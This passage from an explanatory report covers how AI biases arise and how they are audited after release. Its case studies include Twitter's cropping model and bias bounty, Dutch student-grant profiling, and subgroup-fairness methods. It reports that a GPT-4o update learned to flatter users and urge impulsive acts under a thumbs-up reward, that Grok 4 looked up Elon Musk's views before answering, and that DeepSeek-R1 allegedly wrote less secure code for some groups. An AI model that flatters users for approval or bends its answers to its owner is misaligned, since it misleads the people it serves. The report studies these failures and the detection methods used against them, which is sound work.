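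To find out how, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, such as Q and M. In the case they analysed most closely, the first choices were close to even. An agent that matched its partner then kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time, whichever letter it was. A preference for M emerged at the third encounter. After one particular pair of failures, agents chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same history with Q and M swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Without a preference, these two rates would have been equal. Successful encounters then involved the favoured letter more often, which led agents to repeat it until the whole group used it.

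The group's members lack its bias when their memory is empty, a condition that the usual summary omits. The model responded unequally to mirror-image histories, which a tester could have discovered by giving one agent a made-up memory. Hardly any ordinary audit does this. The counterfactual pairs in most studies of CVs, for example, test a model that has made no earlier decisions.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the naming game is well known, so the models may have learned in training that players are supposed to converge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents still have to adapt to the choices they happen to encounter. The objection somewhat weakens the claim that conventions arise spontaneously. It matters less for the bias, because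 learning that players should converge wouldn't explain why they converge on M.

Later work found more ways for a group to differ from its members. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), interaction between agents can amplify a model's preference, create a new one or override the one it had, and the outcome doesn't change steadily with group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500, using three models, including GPT-5 mini. In larger groups, agents followed the majority as strongly or slightly more strongly, while their own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. A large group may therefore settle more easily on an opinion that its members would not have chosen alone.

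A preference for a letter is harmless, but it is an open question whether several screening agents that share notes would settle on a rule about applicants in the same way. None of these experiments tested that.

### Feedback loops in policing and hiring

The best mathematical account of such a loop concerns much simpler software, the programs that use crime records to decide where police patrol. Those patrols then add to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this as an urn of coloured balls, red for recorded crimes in area A and black for those in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

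Even when both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends only on the starting numbers and chance. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to A.

The result is worse if the rates differ even slightly. Suppose patrols discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. While the urn is evenly split, B receives about 52% of the new balls (11 out of every 21). That brings more patrols to B, which then receives a larger share of the new balls. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all the patrols go to B, although B has only about 52% of the crime.

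Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't remove it, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, patrols were split between the two busiest areas, and the busiest should have received 56.7% of them. The urn model sent all of them there when it used only crimes that police discovered. PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used at the time, also failed to settle on the right share in simulations, and its predictions varied widely between runs.

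The remedy is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the program ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. Areas with equal crime rates then add equally to the records. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might fail if officers in some areas don't discover crime at its true rate. It also needs at least a few patrols in every area. The employer who never again hires from a group has no records to reweight, and can correct the mistake only by hiring someone from that group.

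Hiring software can form a similar loop if a firm trains it on its own staff and then hires the people it recommends. Pymetrics makes software that assesses applicants through games. In an interview about a field study of the software, a researcher said its models are trained on each firm's current employees in a role (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The study found that many Black and Asian applicants were adversely affected. The researcher guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but the study had no causal evidence and no data on the employees, so it can't show whether earlier hires shaped later scores.

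The pymetrics models are not language-model agents, for which the evidence still comes from games and simulations. No field study appears to have tracked a deployed agent's decisions and their results long enough to show whether it develops a bias against a group.

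## How do these biases come to light after release?

Most known biases in released systems came to light because somebody compared results. Many users see the product in ordinary use, but each sees only their own results. Journalists and outside researchers can run controlled comparisons, as Bayerischer Rundfunk did with Retorio's video scores. They can also track down the people affected. In 2023, for example, Dutch reporters revealed that checks for student-grant fraud, which had used a risk-scoring algorithm since 2012, fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. But outsiders find only what they think to look for, and they usually can't inspect the training data.

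A company's staff can inspect a model and use it before anyone else does, but they are a small group and may not write or live like its users. The company's usage data covers all users. OpenAI used such data to measure how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but only after a researcher had noticed a few mentions. To find out whether people who write informally get worse answers, a company would first have to identify those people and decide what counts as worse.

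### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photo previews with a model trained on eye-tracking data, which records where people look in a picture. The model scored each part of a photo by how likely it was to catch the eye, a quality called saliency. The crop centred on the highest-scoring point, so if two people stood far apart, the preview could show only one of them.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image cropping favoured his face over a Black colleague's. According to Tech Brew (2021), users spent the weekend testing pictures of people of different races, genders and ages, and the most popular of their tweets drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets. One widely shared picture included both Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed only McConnell.

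These tests were weaker evidence than they looked. The model always crops the same picture the same way, so a thousand people who upload one photo of Obama and McConnell have run a single trial. Users are also more likely to share striking results. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* that Google's cropping tool would have picked Obama from the same picture, while Apple's model would have centred on McConnell's red tie. One Twitter user ran a more careful test, with 92 trials on a standard set of face photos, and the model chose Black faces more often.

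Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company tested the model for bias before releasing it. In each trial, Twitter put two faces in one picture and recorded which had the higher saliency score. It ran 200 trials for each pair of groups (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female) and found no bias. But 200 trials are too few to reliably detect a small bias. Even with an unbiased model, chance could lead to one group being picked anywhere from 43% to 57% of the time. If the model actually favored one group 54% of the time, a test of this size would miss the bias about four times in five.

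After the complaints, Twitter's researchers repeated the test on photos of celebrities, with 10,000 trials per pair (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, 2021). This time the margin of error was about one percentage point. An unbiased model would pick each group 50% of the time. Twitter's model picked women over men 58% of the time and white people over Black people 54% of the time (Twitter, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, 2021). The racial gap was larger among women (57%) than among men (52%).

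That margin accounts only for the random pairing of photos. The collection had only 213 photos of white women, and a different set might have given a different figure. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responds to contrast, because most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. The user who ran 92 trials had used plain white backgrounds, which also fits the contrast explanation, but Yee and colleagues call that explanation speculative.

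Users had also complained that the previews showed women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex and found that at most three in each set were cropped to something other than the head, usually something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues noticed that many of the photos in users' complaints came from red-carpet events. They then tested 336 full-length photos of women in front of sponsors' logos, and 138 of the crops (41%) focused on the body. The model had often centred the crop on a logo or an accessory that happened to be level with the woman's body. The two results don't conflict, because the studies used different kinds of photos. Prabhu and colleagues found the kind that caused trouble by starting from the complaints.

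Twitter started testing uncropped photos in March 2021 and introduced them across its mobile apps that May. It concluded that cropping is a decision "best made by people".

### Whether bounties find what audits miss

In July 2021 Twitter announced a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders to find biases. Twitter modelled it on the rewards software companies offer for reporting security flaws. It shared the cropping model and its code, and asked entrants to find harms "beyond what we identified ourselves". Entrants had a week, and the prizes totalled $7,000.

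Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes several effects that entrants found and Twitter had not tested for. The winner compared altered versions of faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The runner-up found that it rarely picked people with white hair out of a group. Other entrants found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and emojis with lighter skin over those with darker skin.

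Twitter's own study had covered only race and gender, so almost any test of age, weight or script would have produced something new. A company audit with a longer list of traits might have found the same effects. The contest's main contribution was a longer list of traits to test, and some of it came from ordinary users who won no prize. According to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), entrants drew directly on observations and hypotheses that these users had already developed.

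In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) searched for bias bounty programmes up to November 2024 and found only five, all run by American organisations. Publicly disclosed prize money ranged from $7,000 to $24,000 per contest. Twitter's was the only public contest that gave entrants the model and code behind a released product. Two of the others supplied datasets, and the US Defense Department had entrants test an open-source language model without special access. Twitter, now X, has not held another public contest. None of the five research publications that Kucenko and colleagues found appears to compare a bounty with an audit of the same system, so the evidence that bounties find more than audits comes largely from Twitter's week-long contest in 2021.

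The scoring can also steer entrants away from some biases. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more users, and the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected in a report that this discourages people from looking for biases against small groups. A more basic limit is that the company decides whether to hold a contest and which system to open. Twitter chose a system that it had partly withdrawn and whose flaws were already public. Kayser-Bril argues in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the contest mostly revealed how little regulators could do.

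### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too eager to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. This is a bias in this report's sense because the model's answers shifted with the user's apparent opinion or mood.

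The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release test for it. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, has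 a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI chose to launch the model because its test results were good, although a few testers were uneasy. But those results could hardly have revealed this problem. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the signal it had trained the model to increase. A model that learns to flatter people for approval will score better on that test.

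OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the old version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

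OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before release. It also promised to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to consider letting volunteers try some updates early. A sycophancy test won't catch other biases, and hands-on testing can catch them only if the testers notice the problem and take it seriously. About six months after OpenAI made these promises, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often.

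### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out in July 2025. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. They could see this because Grok shows its searches and an outline of its reasoning alongside the answer. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) credits a chain of people on X with the discovery and reports reproducing the behavior on the first attempt. When asked to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

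The behaviour was not consistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok also looked up Musk's posts when users asked about abortion and US immigration.

When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the text did not mention Musk, and it instructed the model to look for sources from all sides of a controversy. An instruction from xAI had been the obvious explanation. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that Musk had deliberately tried to make Grok a challenger to what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy. Willison guessed that Grok had instead inferred whose opinion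 to look for from the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

On July 15 xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It said that when users ask Grok what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, then looks up what xAI or Musk has said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

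This account mostly repeats what users had already read on their screens. It doesn't explain why training produced a model that reasons this way, and xAI did not say in its statement how often the searches happened. A model that had learned Musk's opinions during training could have given the same answers without searching, and users would have had much less evidence of the bias.

### How long discovery took

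| System | In use from | First public notice | Explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student-grant checks | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| Twitter cropping | 2018 | September 2020 | May 2021, partial | March to May 2021 |
| DeepSeek-R1's code | January 2025 | September 2025 | Conjecture only | Not known |
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | By April 27, 2025 | May 2, 2025 | April 27 to 29, 2025 |
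| Grok 4 | July 2025 | By July 11, 2025 | July 15, 2025 | By July 15, 2025 |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | November 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 | From March 2026, incomplete |

People noticed the flattery and the Musk searches within days because they could see them in a single conversation. The cropping bias took more than two years to attract wide attention, and the Dutch case took eleven. Nobody could establish either bias without comparing many people's results. CrowdStrike likewise needed a large test to raise the question of whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for some clients.

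Developers can notice a bias early and still be slow to explain it. OpenAI first measured the goblins in November 2025 but took months to find the cause. Developers can also fix a bias before they fully explain it, as Twitter did when it stopped cropping most photos without establishing why the model preferred some faces. The table contains only biases that somebody found, so the usual delay is probably longer than these cases suggest.

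### Why a single user rarely sees a small bias

Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of requests from most users but 12% from people who write informally. An informal writer who makes 100 requests can expect 12 refusals instead of 10. But the count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance, so even a user who kept a careful tally couldn't detect the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,800 requests from each group.

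Pooling complaints can reveal what no single user could see. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing each group's share of the complaints with its share of the users. If informal writers are 20% of users but send in 35% of complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. They may simply complain more readily. But if they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per bad experience as the average user, then their rate of bad experiences must be at least

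1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

times the average. Dai and colleagues tested the method on mortgage decisions and on reports of vaccine side effects. It identified groups already known to fare worse, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

To use this method, a company has to know which group each complaint comes from and what share of all users belong to that group. It may know users' ages, but it is unlikely to have recorded how formally they write. Users also have to notice that something went wrong, and a slightly worse answer may prompt no complaint. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that many existing systems deal with complaints one at a time instead of combining them.

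### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public catalogue of harm from AI, had reached incident number 1828 by mid-November 2026. Its editors work mainly from news reports. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorts the 148 entries added from May to July into themes. Scams and impersonation account for 27 and political influence for 25, while only five concern jobs, prices or profiling. One of those five is an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately selected employees on protected leave. Atherton warns that the counts partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, a large cluster of entries from Kosovo came from a deliberate search of local news.

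The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger monitor, which had about 19,565 incidents and hazards in December 2026. It is also built from news coverage, and an AI system writes some of the text. Its entry on DeepSeek-R1, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, repeats a newspaper's figure of nearly twice as many flaws in the code for some groups. But the largest increase in CrowdStrike's later report was almost 50%.

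A database built from news can record a bias only after somebody has found it and a reporter has written about it. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience. Companies have better evidence in their complaints and bug reports, but they have a reason not to publish it, because a written record of harm may be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities, and a difference of a few points in refusal rates would rarely qualify. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises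 governments to start with security incidents, because collecting evidence of other harms would meet more resistance from the companies liable for them.

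## How can auditors find badly treated groups in decision records without group labels?

Organisations that score people usually keep records of their decisions, with a few facts about each person. These records often leave out ethnicity and religion, partly because European privacy law restricts collecting them, and they also leave out traits that nobody thought to check. An auditor can still search the records for any group that fares badly, but there are a great many groups to search.

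### The number of possible groups

Suppose the records contain ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether an applicant has a degree or lives in a city. An auditor can define a subgroup by requiring each trait, requiring its absence or ignoring it, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Leaving out the combination that ignores all ten traits, which includes everyone, gives 59,048 subgroups. If the system treats everyone alike and the auditor tests each subgroup at the usual 5% level, about 2,950 tests will give a false alarm.

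The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 59,048 ≈ 0.00000085,

or about 8.5 in ten million. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but it also hides real biases. Suppose a tool accepts 40% of applicants overall but only 30% of a subgroup with 200 members. An auditor who tested only that subgroup would detect the gap about 84% of the time. At the corrected threshold, the chance is under 2%. For an 80% chance of detection, the subgroup would need about 780 members instead of 180.

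Many subgroups are smaller than that. If each trait divides 100,000 applicants evenly and independently of the others, a subgroup defined by eight traits has about 390 members, and 30% of the subgroups are defined by eight or more traits. The correction is also stricter than necessary because these subgroups overlap. An auditor who tests fewer groups can use a less strict threshold, but has to choose the groups without knowing which ones the system treats badly.

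### Letting the data suggest the groups

Clustering sorts people into groups with similar recorded traits. Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published a version for finding bias in 2021, and Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, adapted it for audits. It works as follows:

1. Choose a bias measure, such as 1 for each person the system labelled high risk and 0 for everyone else.
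2. Set aside a random 20% of the records for testing.
3. Split the remaining people into two clusters by similarity. If the traits are categories, the centre of each cluster is its most common value for each trait, and people join the centre that matches them on the most traits.
4. Find the cluster in which the bias measure varies most, and split it in the same way. With a yes-or-no measure, this is the cluster whose rate is closest to 50%. Continue until any further split would create a cluster below a minimum size.
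5. Assign the people set aside in step 2 to the nearest centre, and test whether each cluster's rate differs from everyone else's. Apply the Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters.

With three clusters, the corrected threshold is about 1.7%. The auditor needs fresh records for the test because the procedure looks for clusters that differ and can find some by chance. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues with no real bias, the clusters differed substantially on the data used to find them, but the differences disappeared on new data. In the simulations, the Bonferroni correction also made real differences harder to detect, even with only five clusters.

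The clustering method uses the bias measure only to choose which cluster to split next. It splits that cluster by similarity, so a badly treated group can end up spread over several clusters in which most people are treated well.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

The largest test of this method used records from DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. The profile was a fixed table of points, with no machine learning:

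risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + an adjustment).

The education factor ranged from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education. The adjustment applied only to some students whose age had changed since they registered. Without it, an 18-year-old at the lowest vocational levels who lived within a kilometre of their parents usually scored 120, while a 22-year-old university student more than 50 kilometres away scored 12. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. DUO staff then reviewed students in order of score and chose whom to investigate.

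Over those years, officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024). In June 2023, the broadcaster NOS and the investigative journalists of Investico reported on 376 cases from 32 lawyers who had defended accused students. In 97% of them, the student had an ethnic minority background. People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those accused, so this figure could not measure the bias in DUO's checks. In response, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, still stopped the use of the algorithm and ordered an investigation.

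In March 2024 the consultancy PwC concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and Dijkgraaf apologised. The government later announced €61 million in compensation. The Dutch data protection authority also found that DUO had broken EU privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory*.

PwC did not have firm figures on students' origins. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied group-level figures covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by the foundation Algorithm Audit, used them to compare students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. In 2014, the profile labelled students with a non-European background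 high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff chose them for visits 6.2 times as often. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

Most of the disparity therefore arose after the algorithm had labelled students by risk. Among students labelled high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Among low-risk students, the ratio was 1.8. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate the cause. One possible cause is the work instructions, which exempted student houses from visits and treated living with relatives as a reason to check.

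DUO also recorded more misuse among students with a non-European background, but it had checked them far more often. Its random sample was too small to show whether their real rate of misuse was higher. A Dutch state commission has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and to check either everyone or people chosen at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. A large enough random sample would also show whether rates of misuse differ between groups.

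### What clustering found in the same records

Holstege and colleagues applied their clustering tool to 214,599 students from 2014 and 38,976 from 2019. The tool had each student's type of education, age band and distance from their parents, but no information about origin. It found three clusters in the 2014 data:

| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
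| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

On the records set aside for testing, the profile had labelled 49% of the cluster with more vocational students high risk, against 14% of everyone else, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The cluster of students in higher professional education differed from the rest by only two percentage points, but this was also statistically significant. Almost any difference is significant with tens of thousands of records, so auditors also have to look at the size of the difference. The 2019 data split into two clusters. The profile had labelled 46% of students in the first cluster high risk and 17% in the second, and an estimated 36% of students in the first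 and 14% in the second had a non-European background.

The estimates in the last column come from Statistics Netherlands, which had reported the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. The clusters correlate only loosely with migration background. The table implies that only about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in the cluster with the highest risk scores, and that most of that cluster had a Dutch or other European background. If the profile had treated everyone within a cluster alike, it would have labelled students with a non-European background high risk about 1.5 times as often as other students. The ratio in the official audit was 2.0. That audit used a slightly different comparison group, but the clusters probably still understate the disparity.

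The case is also an easier test than it seems. The tool used the same three traits as the profile, so its clusters largely reproduced the profile's rules. Anyone with the table of points could see that vocational students who live near their parents get high scores. Neither the table nor the clustering shows that many of these students have a non-European background, which was known only from Statistics Netherlands data. Several of the researchers also work for Algorithm Audit, which had already carried out the official audit, so they knew what bias to expect. Clustering is more useful when a model uses hundreds of inputs and nobody can read its rules.

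The re-audit missed the manual selection, where most of the disparity arose, because it examined only the profile's labels. It also left out 34,050 students from 2014 who had no risk score, sometimes because DUO did not know how far away their parents lived. It could not compare the profile's accuracy between clusters because DUO had checked the facts for only 3,179 students.

Clustering doesn't explain who the members of a cluster are. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concluded that DUO had discriminated by socio-economic status as well as by race, and a cluster with many vocational students who live near home is consistent with both. Clustering can't settle which of these ways of describing the group matters, or whether type of schooling deserves protection in its own right.

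### Checking every subgroup of a given kind

Clustering tests only the few groups it forms. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proposes searching a whole class of subgroups, such as every combination of a list of traits. In its example, half the population are men and half are women, and half of each sex is Black and half is white. A system that accepts only Black men and white women accepts half of each sex and half of each race. It passes an audit of each trait alone, yet rejects every Black woman and every white man. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, after drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen without anyone intending it.

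They score the unfairness to a subgroup as

share of people in the subgroup × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate|,

and call a system fair if no subgroup in the class scores above a chosen limit. Black women in the example score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The class has to be limited in some way, because every imperfect system is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong.

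Kearns and colleagues proved that, for a suitably limited class of subgroups, a large enough sample gives accurate scores for all of them at once. With yes-or-no traits, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of traits, so going from 10 traits to 20 roughly doubles it, even though the number of subgroups rises from 59,048 to about 3.5 billion. The guarantee is less useful for small subgroups because the score weights each gap by the subgroup's size. A subgroup with 1% of the people could face a gap of 50 percentage points and still score only 0.005.

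To find the worst-treated subgroup without checking billions of them, the auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from the listed traits. If the traits help predict the decisions, the people the model predicts will be rejected are a subgroup that the system tends to reject. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding unfair subgroups is essentially as hard as this kind of prediction. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do either for every dataset, even when the subgroups are simple combinations of traits. Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, but they may miss the worst subgroup.

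A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tested whether fairness on single traits is enough in practice. It used four datasets, on crime in American communities, bar exam results, school performance and income. The researchers trained models to have similar false positive rates across the groups defined by each single trait, such as race or gender. In the crime data, a false positive is a community that the model wrongly predicts to have a high rate of violent crime. On every dataset except the bar exam one, these models were still considerably more unfair to subgroups than models trained with subgroups in mind.

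To train those fairer models, the researchers repeatedly had an auditing program find the worst-treated subgroup, then penalised the model for treating that subgroup unfairly. On the crime data, this cut the largest unfairness score from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a subgroup with 10% of the communities, that means a gap of less than 5 percentage points instead of 26. The model's error rate rose from 12% to 16%. The researchers measured these results on the training records, at most 2,053 per dataset, so the improvement on new cases could be smaller.

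The auditor must still supply the list of traits. Kearns and colleagues had protected categories in mind, but the mathematics would work just as well with hobbies or types of school. The subgroups can also be hard to explain to a court or to the people affected. In the crime data, each subgroup consisted of the communities whose weighted sum of 18 characteristics exceeded a cut-off.

### Accurate predictions for every subgroup

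When a system predicts a probability, an auditor can check whether the predictions are accurate for each group instead of comparing acceptance rates. A predictor is calibrated if about 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of repaying a loan do repay, and likewise for other predictions. But a calibrated predictor can still treat people badly. Suppose half the residents of a district have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 30% chance. A lender that gives them all 60% is calibrated for the district, but if it rejects applicants with that score, it refuses loans to good borrowers who would have repaid.

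Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires predictions to be approximately calibrated for every sufficiently large subgroup in a broad class, such as all combinations of four recorded traits. For example, if the good borrowers in the district are those with a steady job and no debts, the lender's prediction for them must be about 90%. The subgroups may overlap and don't need to involve a protected category.

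The method looks for a subgroup whose predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it can turn any existing predictor into a multicalibrated one that is at least as accurate. This is a considerable advantage over fairness measures that require equal outcomes, which often reduce accuracy. In the worst case, though, finding the subgroups with inaccurate predictions is as hard as the search by Kearns and colleagues.

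Multicalibration corrects only errors that a model introduces when it learns from the data, so any bias in the data remains. A predictor trained on DUO's records of misuse could be multicalibrated and still overstate the risk for students with a non-European background, because DUO had looked for misuse mainly among them. Multicalibration also allows error rates to differ between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a forecaster who correctly gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city 20%. Every dry day in the first city had an 80% forecast of rain, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

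### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, tried to protect groups without listing any traits. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A small group has little effect on the average, so the model may serve it badly. If people in the group then stop using the product, they supply even less data for the next version.

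Their method, distributionally robust optimization, gives more weight to the examples that the model gets most wrong. For a threshold η, it minimises the average of

(loss − η)², counting only examples whose loss is above η.

If a group is doing badly, many of its members will have losses above the threshold, so training will concentrate on them even though nobody has identified the group. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the method controls an upper limit on the average loss of every group above a chosen minimum size. Choosing a smaller minimum makes the limit looser.

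Researchers tested the method on a phone-style autocomplete system, using 1,000 survey responses from people who copied out tweets in either African-American English or standard American English. From the responses, they simulated how satisfied each group would be over time. When African-American English was the minority dialect, the method raised its users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The figures for standard English fell slightly. The researchers assigned the tweets, so participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

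Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have historically faced discrimination. It also can't distinguish a neglected minority from a set of mislabelled or malicious examples, since the model does badly on both. Another drawback for auditors is that the method produces a different model but doesn't describe who was badly served by the old one.

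### Finding groups of errors in images

Photographs and scans have no columns of traits to combine. A slice is a set of examples that share some characteristic, and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a model does badly. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. They do worse on patients without a drain, including those with an untreated collapsed lung. Hospitals may not record which X-rays show a drain, so an auditor can't simply compare a model's results on X-rays with and without one.

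*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the search in three steps. First, a model trained on images and their descriptions turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino then groups images that have similar embeddings and on which the tested model makes similar errors. Finally, it searches for a phrase whose embedding is close to those of the group and gives that phrase as a description.

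The researchers set up 1,235 tests of Domino with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some tests the slice was rare in the training data. In others it had many wrong labels, or the model could rely on a misleading cue such as the chest drain. Domino found the slice in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

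Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the slices, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is sound. Slice discovery also requires the correct answer for every example. A later scan can confirm a collapsed lung, but there is often no agreed answer about whether an applicant deserved an interview. Without one, the auditor can look for groups with low acceptance rates, but not for groups on which the model makes mistakes.

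### Traits that nobody recorded

All of these methods depend on what the records contain. The three traits in DUO's table were education, age and distance. If staff had avoided visiting students with Dutch surnames, clustering by those traits would have shown this only to the extent that surnames correlate with them. If a video-scoring tool gave higher scores to applicants with bookshelves in their videos, this would not appear in a table of applicants' ages and degrees, however many subgroups the auditor searched. Worst-group training needs no table of traits, but a model can learn to serve a neglected group better only if its inputs contain some information about what that group needs.

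Keeping the original letters, photographs or videos helps because an embedding can capture details that nobody entered in a table. But it captures only distinctions that were useful in the embedding model's training. A model trained mainly to recognise the subject of a text may give a formal and an informal letter about the same job nearly identical embeddings, and a clustering method could not then separate them. An auditor who can run the decision system, and not just read its past decisions, can avoid this problem by altering the inputs and comparing the results.

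## How can auditors search a model for biases nobody has listed?

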